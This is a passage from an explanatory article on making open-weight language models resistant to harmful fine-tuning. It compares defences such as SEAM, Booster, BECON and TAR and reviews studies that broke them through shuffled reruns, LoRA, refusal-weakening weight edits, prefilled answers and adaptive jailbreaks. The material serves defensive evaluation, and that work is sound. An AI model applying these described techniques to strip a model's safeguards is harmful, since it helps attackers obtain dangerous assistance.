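Let *g*<sub>a</sub> be the gradient on harmful examples and *g*<sub>b</sub> the gradient on ordinary ones. A harmful training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η*g*<sub>a</sub>, which changes the model's error on ordinary text, *L*<sub>b</sub>, to approximately

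$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\;\approx\; L_b(\theta)-\eta\, g_a\cdot g_b$$

A harmful training step also improves ordinary performance if the two gradients point in similar directions, making the product *g*<sub>a</sub> · *g*<sub>b</sub> positive, and worsens it if they point in opposing directions, making the product negative. With gradients of length 1, a cosine similarity of −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds about 0.05 to the ordinary error.

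SEAM therefore minimises

$$L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The first term raises the model's error on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The middle term trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without it, the model lost most of its ordinary ability before any attack. The last term makes the gradients point in opposing directions.

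Wang and colleagues defended Llama 2 7B using seven categories of harmful data, then attacked it with the other seven. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average rating and ability is the average score on four general tests, both in per cent. Before the attack, the defended model scored 3.8 for harmfulness and 50.9 for ability.

| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
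|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 2.5 times as high | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 4 times | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 times | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 10 times | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At high learning rates the defended model collapsed, as intended. The gentlest attack, in the first row, is the most worrying because it succeeded by a standard Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. The attack was still much less effective than on the undefended model.

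An attacker also loses little when the model collapses. Wang and colleagues found a collapsed model extremely hard to restore, but someone who has downloaded the weights can delete the ruined copy and try again with gentler training. To get a useful model, the attacker has to add the harmful behaviour without the damage, and mixing harmful examples into ordinary data is an obvious candidate. SEAM held up well in a test where 20% of the data was harmful, with a harmfulness score of 9.5 against 76.6 for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues also tried several other adaptive attacks, but they leave attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's abilities to future work.

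The defence made the model only slightly worse for honest users. Its average on the general tests was 0.8 points lower than the original model's, and it learned most harmless tasks about as well. The largest loss was on school maths, from 18.8% to 17.3%.

### Slowing the attacker down

Simulating 64 steps of an attack for every step of training is expensive. *Booster* (2024) simulates only one. It trains the model to refuse while penalising the amount by which a single harmful step would reduce the error on harmful answers:

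$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\right]$$

Here *g* is the gradient of *L*<sub>harm</sub> and α is the size of the simulated step. The term in brackets is 0.5 if one step would cut the harmful error from 2.0 to 1.5, and 0.05 if it would cut the error only to 1.95. The first stage of Antibody, the defence for fine-tuning services, uses the same kind of penalty.

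Each update takes three passes through the model: one for the refusals and two for the harmful data, before and after the simulated step. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, Booster left the model less harmful than ordinary safety training did in all nine cases. On school maths with 20% harmful data, for example, it reduced the harmful score of Llama 2 7B from 23.94% to 9.06%.

In conference slides on Booster, Huang (2025) reports that the error on harmful answers falls more slowly when a Booster model is attacked, but also starts lower than hoped. Ordinary safety training raises this error as a side effect, and Booster loses much of that increase.

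In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Booster with Vaccine. The combination produced the least harmful content, while Booster alone kept the most refusals, at five out of ten (50%). They tested each version once on ten prompts, so the 50% figure has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

#### A worked example

How much an attacker can be slowed depends on the shape of the harmful loss around the released weights. Suppose the loss depends on one weight, which is a distance *x* from the attacker's ideal value:

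$$L(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,x^2$$

The number *c* is the curvature, which measures how sharply the sides of this bowl rise. The gradient is *cx*, so a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance by (1 − η*c*). The number of steps needed to reduce it to 1% of its starting value is

$$t=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln|1-\eta c|}$$

With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes 10% of the remaining distance, and the attacker needs 44 steps. If the defender flattens the bowl to a curvature of 0.01, each step removes only 0.1%, and the attacker needs about 4,600 steps.

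The attacker can respond by raising the learning rate. If this were the only weight, a rate of 100 would bring it to its best value in one step. But suppose a second weight still has a curvature of 1. At any rate above 2, each step overshoots that weight's best value by more than the original distance, so the error grows until training fails. The attacker can safely use a rate of about 1.9, at which the flat direction takes about 240 steps. The defence therefore makes the attack five or six times as long, rather than a hundred times.

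The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, known as the condition number, therefore limits the attacker. In the example it is 1/0.01 = 100. At half a second per step and $2 an hour, an attack that costs $1,000 takes 3.6 million steps, which would require a condition number of about 1.5 million. That estimate assumes plain gradient descent, but common training algorithms adjust the step size separately for each weight, which can undo some of the imbalance in curvature.

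#### Immunization by condition number

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) based a defence on this ratio in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. They studied an attacker who leaves most of a model unchanged and trains only a linear layer on top. They call the model immunized if it makes the condition number much larger for the harmful task, doesn't make it larger for the wanted task, and still performs the wanted task well.

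Whether a model can slow harmful fine-tuning while speeding up ordinary fine-tuning depends on how the two datasets differ. Suppose the harmful data give curvatures of 4 and 1 in two directions, while the ordinary data give 1 and 4. Both condition numbers are 4. If the model doubles the scale of the first direction, the curvature in that direction rises fourfold for both tasks. The harmful curvatures become 16 and 1, for a condition number of 16, while the ordinary ones become 4 and 4, for a condition number of 1. If both datasets had started with curvatures of 4 and 1, the same change would have slowed both tasks equally. Zheng and colleagues show that when the directions of the two datasets line up perfectly, no model can slow one task while speeding up the other.

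Their proofs cover only linear models. The method also worked on two larger kinds of image classifier, but they did not test it on language models, whose harmful and harmless answers share grammar, facts and style.

#### Flat regions

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a high condition number isn't enough. The argument for it rests on a standard result about gradient descent:

$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2$$

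Here θ* is the attacker's ideal set of weights, θ<sub>t</sub> the weights after *t* steps and κ the condition number. The formula gives the maximum time that training can take. A large κ raises this maximum, but the attack may still finish much sooner.

In the two-weight example, suppose both weights start at a distance of 1 from the attacker's ideal. The steep direction then contributes 0.5 to the harmful loss and the flat one only 0.005. At a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker removes 99% of the total loss in 44 steps, although the weight in the flat direction has hardly moved. The condition number is 100 throughout, but it slows progress only in the flat direction, which accounts for about 1% of the initial loss.

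Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the harmful gradient must also be small around the released weights, so that the model sits on a plateau. Their method, BECON, combines a one-step penalty much like Booster's with two terms that increase the condition number. Because calculating a language model's true curvature is impractical, BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and uses the largest and smallest squared gradients among them as rough stand-ins for the largest and smallest curvature.

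The plateau penalty accounted for most of the reduction in harmful score. On school maths with 20% harmful data, the score was 23.94% with ordinary safety training. Adding only the condition-number terms reduced it to 20.13%, adding only the plateau penalty reduced it to 10.40%, and adding both reduced it to 3.72%.

Those figures are for a service that controls the training. Nguyen and colleagues also simulated someone who downloads Llama 2 7B and fine-tunes it on harmful data alone. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after different numbers of passes through that data.

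| Defence | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.63 | 50.64 | 54.51 | 55.08 | 54.94 |
| Representation Noising | 13.02 | 16.31 | 15.74 | 43.35 | 55.79 |
| BECON | 1.00 | 3.43 | 27.47 | 50.21 | 52.50 |

BECON was by far the best defence against short attacks, but after 100 passes all three models were about equally harmful. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, so at most it offers weak resistance. The comparison may be unfair to TAR, because every attack in the table used LoRA, one of TAR's known weaknesses.

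BECON helped more clearly with unlearning. After a standard unlearning method, Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, answered 26% of questions on dangerous biology correctly, about what guessing would give. Three passes of retraining raised this to 51% without BECON, but it stayed at 26% with BECON. With 60 retraining examples, accuracy was 63% without BECON and 36% with it. The defence also had some drawbacks for ordinary users. In the open-weight tests, accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 76.30% to 71.74%, and the model learned school maths less well than before.

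### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

All these methods start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge and try to make that knowledge hard to reach. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead argues that filtering the pretraining data can itself build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. It focuses on knowledge that could contribute to biological risks. The developer removes documents on the dangerous subject, then pretrains the model on the rest.

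With a single training step on harmless biology text, Che and colleagues could often restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. The argument for filtering training data is that harmless text can't restore facts the model never learned, whatever the learning rate.

The weakness of filtering is that a model may work out what was removed. Li and colleagues tested this in their artificial world of invented drugs, where they could control everything the model read. Each drug or pair of drugs led to a safe or dangerous outcome. They treated statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as legitimate, because patients need to know about side effects, but treated the reverse, answering which drug causes heart failure, as harmful. They then pretrained small models of 135 million weights on different versions of the data.

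Removing only the harmful statements left legitimate ones that the model could reverse, which led to the 43.2% failure rate after harmless fine-tuning mentioned earlier. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings gave a higher failure rate, 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89% because the model had also lost much of what it needed to answer them.

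This test made the inference easy by design, since each harmful fact was the reverse of a harmless one. Real instructions for making a weapon involve many steps and practical details that a model can't get by reversing a sentence in a textbook. The result is a reason for caution about filtering where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap closely, but it is little evidence of how well filtering works for specialised material that few ordinary users need.

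Filtering pretraining data also has inherent limits. The developer has to choose which subjects to exclude before pretraining, and can't apply the method to a model that is already trained. Filtering doesn't prevent harmful uses that need no special knowledge, such as writing abusive messages or fraudulent emails. And someone who has the missing documents may not need to retrain the model, because they can paste the text into a prompt and ask for help with it.

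## Testing whether a defence holds

Developers who report that a model resists harmful fine-tuning usually support the claim with a list of attacks that failed. This evidence is weak if the attacks were weak. Many published defences for image classifiers and chatbots failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them, and outside testers have since had similar success against tamper-resistant models.

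### The record of broken defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. According to those papers, the defences would hold even against an attacker who knew the weights. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, which prevented or distorted the calculation that attacks such as PGD use to find changes to a picture that increase the classifier's error. Pictures that fooled the classifier still existed but were harder to find. Athalye and colleagues replaced the broken calculation with workable approximations, which defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

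One of the defeated defences randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack that averages over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. They could not disprove the robustness that Mądry and colleagues claimed for their adversarial training.

Their paper also sets a standard for testing, which is to use an adaptive attack. Someone designs this attack after the defence is finished, knowing how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. If the defence's designers then change it, they need a new adaptive attack, just as a developer needs fresh test data after training on the old data.

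Athalye and colleagues also suggest counting the best attack on each picture instead of the best attack overall. Let *s*<sub>a</sub>(*i*) be 1 if attack *a* succeeds on picture *i* and 0 if it fails. For *n* pictures, the success rate of the best single attack and the success rate of all the attacks together are

$$\max_{a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_a(i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{a}\; s_a(i)$$

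If one attack works on half the pictures and another works on the other half, the best single attack succeeds on 50% of them, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on all of them.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test against adaptive attacks, but this didn't make them robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. No single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, so they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

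The same thing then happened with chatbots. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email). The designers had mostly reported that attacks succeeded at rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used automated searches and an online competition with more than 500 participants, and succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences. One of these, representation rerouting, had withstood every prompt attack almost perfectly in the unlearning tests by Che and colleagues, but an automated attack adapted to it succeeded on every request in a standard set of harmful requests.

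People were still better attackers than the software. On a selected set of cases, the 500 participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A typical attacker does not have 500 people, but only one person has to find a working method and publish it for others to use it.

### Two tamper-resistant models re-tested

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested two defences against fine-tuning. Representation Noising pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Small changes to the tests reversed the results, even though the researchers used the designers' released weights and stayed within each defence's threat model.

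#### Running the same attack again

The smallest change Qi and colleagues made was to shuffle the training examples. The original test of Representation Noising always used the same order, so repeating it gave the same result. With shuffling, they ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 7B Chat after the same attack.

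A later evaluation of TAR repeated three attacks from the original paper on the model meant to lack knowledge of dangerous biology. In the original paper, two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%, where guessing scores 25%. In the new tests, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the accuracy of the original model. The published figures fell within the range of the new results, so the designers had reported them correctly but had not seen how much the outcome could vary.

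A short calculation shows how little a few failed runs prove. If an attack works in a share *p* of runs, the probability that *k* runs all fail is

$$(1-p)^k$$

If an attack's success rate *p* is 45%, five runs in a row will all fail about 5% of the time, so five failures can't rule out a rate that high at the usual 95% confidence. Forty failures in a row would rule out any success rate above about 7%.

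#### Changing the software, the settings or the questions

Qi and colleagues also replaced the designers' training software with a widely used program from Hugging Face. The attacks became more reliable, and Representation Noising gave no more protection than ordinary safety training. The designers' program had calculated the error on the prompts and filler tokens as well as on the answers, which may have weakened their attacks. About 75% of the test requests had also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it, so the original test gave little evidence about how the defence handles unfamiliar requests.

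One attack on TAR had sometimes failed, but it succeeded consistently after a minor change to the learning-rate schedule. The earlier failures probably occurred because the defended model produced extremely large gradients in the first few steps, which damaged it before the attacker could recover any knowledge. TAR seems to have relied on this instability, which an attacker can avoid. Qi and colleagues found this weakness by working out why the defence worked. A search through random settings might have missed it.

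The format of the questions also mattered. The first TAR model released scored no better than guessing when it was graded only on the answer letter it rated most likely. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the normal chat format and graded the full written answers, it scored above 45%. A second version no longer had this problem but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

Fine-tuning on data without any dangerous content largely reversed both Representation Noising and TAR, so neither method had removed what it was supposed to remove. For Representation Noising, 100 harmless examples were enough. For TAR, fine-tuning on text that the method itself uses to preserve the model's ordinary knowledge brought back much of the dangerous knowledge.

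#### What an average can hide

The TAR paper originally reported an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these fine-tuned the model on one dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which broke the defence, so the average gave very little weight to the most effective attacks.

The claims for TAR have since become more modest. Qi and colleagues quote an early version of the paper that claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and list 26 attacks. They say they added some of these attacks during development, after the attacks had broken earlier versions of the method. Adding them was a sensible way to improve the defence, but by the standard of Athalye and colleagues, the same attacks can't also serve as its final test.

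### TamperBench: searching for the worst case

Nobody could compare the defences because each came with its own attacks and measures. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. The models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, and five were defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data to imitate accidents. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and three of these also used a jailbreak technique. The last changed the model's internal representations without training it.

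For each pair of model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and used the earlier results to choose the next ones. That makes 7,560 trials in all. Hossain and colleagues then reported the most harmful result for each pair, provided that the model was still useful. If *H*(*k*) is the StrongREJECT score after trial *k*, *U*(*k*) the MMLU-Pro score and *U*<sub>0</sub> the MMLU-Pro score before the attack, the reported value is

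$$\max_{k}\; H(k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(k) \ge 0.9\,U_0$$

The 10% limit on lost utility prevents the search from selecting a badly damaged model. Qwen3-8B scored 59% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, so a trial counted only if the model still scored at least 53%. Without the limit, the search for the highest StrongREJECT score under full fine-tuning selected a model that scored 18% on MMLU-Pro. That model complied with harmful requests, but it had lost so much ability that it would probably give poor help with a difficult crime.

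The limit is somewhat rough because Hossain and colleagues used only 560 of the MMLU-Pro questions. A score of 59% therefore has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with a permitted drop of about 6. The real error in the comparison is probably smaller, because the model answered the same questions each time. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions fell that much too in 79% to 89% of cases.

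#### Results for ordinary models

All 21 models reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack while staying within the utility limit. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Combining harmful data with a jailbreak technique was the most effective attack on 14 of the models. Its average score was 0.84, slightly higher than that of ordinary harmful fine-tuning, which averaged 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 without it.

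In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA raised the scores of Llama 3 70B to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, both higher than the scores of the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families under that attack.

#### Results for defended models

To test defences, Hossain and colleagues attacked models that the designers had released, and also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models.

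The released TAR model had a worst score 0.12 below that of undefended Llama 3 8B, the largest improvement reported for a released model. However, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so an attacker could satisfy it with a model that was already much less capable. Part of the loss came from TAR not following the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

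When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it reduced the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the chat version of Llama 3 8B and made no difference on the other two models. On both chat models, the score stayed within 0.04 of its undefended value with four of the other defences, including Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated harmful step has little effect. Targeted Vaccine and another defence, CTRL, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the models' harmfulness scores still averaged at least 0.70.

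Several of these defences were meant to resist weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and this time also searched for the best defence settings. Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of Booster and TAR had a score of at least 0.82, whatever their settings.

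Booster could therefore be useful on a fine-tuning service that limits training to a few dozen steps and receives mostly harmless data. It offers almost nothing to a developer who releases weights. A service provider would still have to test Booster on its own model, because results differed greatly between Qwen and Llama.

TamperBench probably understates what a skilled attacker can do. Its nine attacks are general methods, and the benchmark tunes only their settings to each defence, over 40 trials. If a defence did well, researchers would still need to test it against an attack designed specifically for it. The experiments also cover only refusals, so they don't test models whose developers filtered dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text.

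### Attacks that don't use fine-tuning

An attacker can also defeat a defence without fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They trained their own versions of TAR and of SEAM, which is meant to make harmful training damage the model. They then used two attacks that appeared earlier in other contexts: editing the weights directly to weaken refusals, and supplying the first words of the answer. In their summary, the success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test.

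Kuo and colleagues' main results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each defended model answered, on three standard sets of requests. They made 96 edited versions of each model. The middle column of results is for the version that did best in a preliminary test, and the last column counts a request as answered if any of the 96 versions answered it.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | One edited version | Any of 96 versions |
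|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 58 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 84 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 30 | 62 or 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 8 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 40 | 33 or 77 |

The paper gives two different figures for TAR in two of the rows. The higher HarmBench figure is more plausible, because a single version already answered 40% of the requests.

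The highest success rates apply to an attacker who keeps many edited versions and can recognise a good answer. That is realistic for someone who wants abusive text, but less so for someone who can't judge whether chemical instructions are correct. SEAM still failed by the stricter measure on two of the three sets. TAR did better, although it answered 29% of the HarmBench requests without any attack. It also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM.

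Supplying the opening of the answer added at most 9 percentage points by itself on these models. It was more effective on smaller models and when combined with the edit. On a SEAM model with 3 billion weights, the edit alone succeeded 41% of the time on BeaverTails, and the two attacks together succeeded 80% of the time.

Kuo and colleagues also tried to repair the weakness by simulating the weight edit during training. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, adding this to TAR reduced the success rate of the edit from 83% to 67%, and that of harmful fine-tuning from 50.4% to 43.0%. An attacker using the edit would still succeed on most requests. The 83% measured without the repair is far above the 26% in the table, although the defence, model family and requests were the same, so TAR's resistance to the edit seems to depend heavily on how it is trained.

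*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, similarly argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

Defenders can reply that a safeguard does not have to be unbreakable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) accept in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. At best, practical defences can therefore make harmful fine-tuning laborious enough to stop some attackers.

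This argument depends on how much extra work a defence creates for the attacker, and security researchers are sceptical of it when the extra work is small. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence has not become more robust if finding a successful attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise don't accept a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

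Defences against harmful fine-tuning so far add little to the cost of an attack. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when others test them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or 2 cents per step. At that price, several hundred steps cost less than $20.

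At 2 cents, each step costs much more than in the earlier example, where 10,000 steps cost $2.80. At $2 an hour, 2 cents pays for 36 seconds of computing per step, compared with half a second in that example. A step can involve a few short examples or many long ones, so the number of steps means little unless the designer also reports how much data or computing each step used.

Larger models would cost more to attack. If the cost of a step grows in proportion to the number of weights, 10,000 steps on a model 100 times as large would cost about $20,000. But the same post notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed changes with model size, so it could rise or fall.

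Even a high price for fine-tuning protects a model only if there is no cheaper route. The attacker pays

$$C = \min\left(C_{\text{fine-tuning}},\; C_{\text{weight edit}},\; C_{\text{prompt}},\; C_{\text{other model}}\right)$$

where the last term is the cost of using a different model that is just as good. Suppose a defence raises the cost of fine-tuning from $10 to $20,000, but a weight edit still works and costs $5, as it did for the 70-billion-weight model that Arditi and colleagues edited. The attacker's cost was $5 before the defence and is $5 after it.

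An attacker also has to pay the cost only once. If someone spends $20,000 removing a model's safeguards and uploads the result, and 10,000 people download it, the cost is $2 per download. A defence for open weights therefore has to deter the most determined person who is willing to share the result, not just the average user.

The case for a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning harder without preventing it is stronger in some situations than in others. Qi and colleagues accept protection against accidental damage as real progress, provided that the designers claim nothing more. A defence that lasts for a few hundred steps may also be enough for a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit the number of steps and block direct edits to the weights.

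The third is a model that never learned the dangerous material, so the attacker has to supply it. According to Casper and colleagues, recent studies suggest that filtering whole areas of science from the training data can give durable protection, while filtering out simpler behaviour, such as toxicity, does not. The results are still mixed, and Casper and colleagues cite one study that found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

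### A checklist for claims of resistance

The claim "our model resists fine-tuning" is more useful if it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, as the rating on a safe does. Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't imply that the safe is impossible to open.

A checklist can expose a weak claim, but it can't prove a strong one. Athalye and colleagues published five warning signs of obfuscated gradients and noted that these might not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence without the five signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that this was a mistake, because some defences that rely on obfuscated gradients don't show the signs.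 The same caution applies to these six checks:

1. Attacks: look for at least one attack that someone designed for this defence after it was finished. The report should give the result of every attack separately, because an average can hide the one that works.
2. Settings searched: find out how many learning rates, schedules, datasets and random seeds the testers tried, and whether they used both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The number should be at least as large as the attacker in the threat model could afford.
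3. Steps: check how long the longest attack ran, what it cost in dollars and whether harmfulness was still rising when it ended. *TamperTest*, a testing framework from 2026, measures the model throughout fine-tuning for this reason, instead of only before and after.
4. Utility: compare the defended model with the original before any attack, on several kinds of task. Then check that the attacked model is still capable, since a high harmfulness score from a ruined model exaggerates the danger.
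5. Other routes: look for results on direct weight edits, changes to activations, supplied openings, ordinary jailbreaks and fine-tuning on harmless data. If the designers exclude any of these, the claim should say so.
6. Independent testers: prefer results from people who did not design the defence but had its weights, its code and a full description of how it works. They should use test questions that played no part in training it.

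## Judging how much the threat matters for a given model

Current defences don't stop a determined person from removing a downloadable model's refusals, so its developer should assume that someone will. How much this matters depends on what the altered copy adds to the tools attackers already have, and on whether anyone can withdraw it afterwards.

### Added harm

Suppose that criminals make *n* serious attempts a month at some crime. Their chance of success is *p*<sub>old</sub> with the best tools they already have and *p*<sub>new</sub> with the retrained model. If the model keeps its advantage for *T* months and each success does harm *H*, the added harm is

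$$\Delta = n\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})\,T\,H$$

If attackers make 100 attempts a month and the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, it causes an average of one extra success every two months. A provider that notices the misuse of a hosted model and withdraws it after a month limits this to half an extra success on average. If the weights are public and nobody else releases an equally good model for six months, the average is three extra successes.

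Nobody can measure these quantities well, but the formula helps a developer decide which evidence to look for. *p*<sub>old</sub> has to account for every alternative, including other open-weight models and jailbreaks of hosted ones, some of which cost under $300 to find in July 2026. A small chat model that performs worse than models already on the internet therefore adds almost nothing to deliberate misuse, even if anyone can retrain it in an hour. The tutoring company's chatbot probably adds little too, because fine-tuning services mostly offer small or ageing models. Its main danger is accidental harm to pupils, and the company can switch the chatbot off. A developer about to release the most capable downloadable model is in a much worse position, because attackers have nothing as good and nobody can recall the weights.

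### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that developers of other open models had reported how often their released versions refused unsafe requests, which is poor evidence of how a retrained copy would behave.

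The researchers assumed an attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering the model's scores on general tests. They then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

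They compared these copies with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy treats a model as a serious new danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table summarises the results for the biology copy.

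| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference | Better |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus answers |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek | Worse |
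| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better | Worse |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with a browser.

After training for hacking, the model's score on professional hacking contests rose slightly, within the margin of error, but stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

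OpenAI gave two reasons for release. First, its safety advisers concluded that even the retrained copies did not reach "High", according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Second, on most biology tests, at least one open model already came close to the retrained copy, so the release would add little to what attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues accepted that it might still add a small amount of biological risk.

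#### Objections to the argument

OpenAI has not published what score would count as "High", so outsiders can't check how close the model came to that threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined, for example, to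 let the model make several attempts on every test and keep the best, which might have revealed more skill.

The comparison with o3 is weak evidence about added risk. OpenAI could monitor and block anyone using o3, which ran on its servers, so a downloadable model nearly as good would still have given attackers something new. The comparison with open models is more relevant, though it probably overstated the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model and so underestimated what an attacker could do with the others. The result also depended on when the comparison was made. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study, and SecureBio's tests, which compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek, found that gpt-oss generally did better.

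A real attacker might also get further than OpenAI's researchers. The researchers had little training data for some skills, used simple tools, and did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining text. METR notes that the threat model leaves out richer organisations, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the weights.

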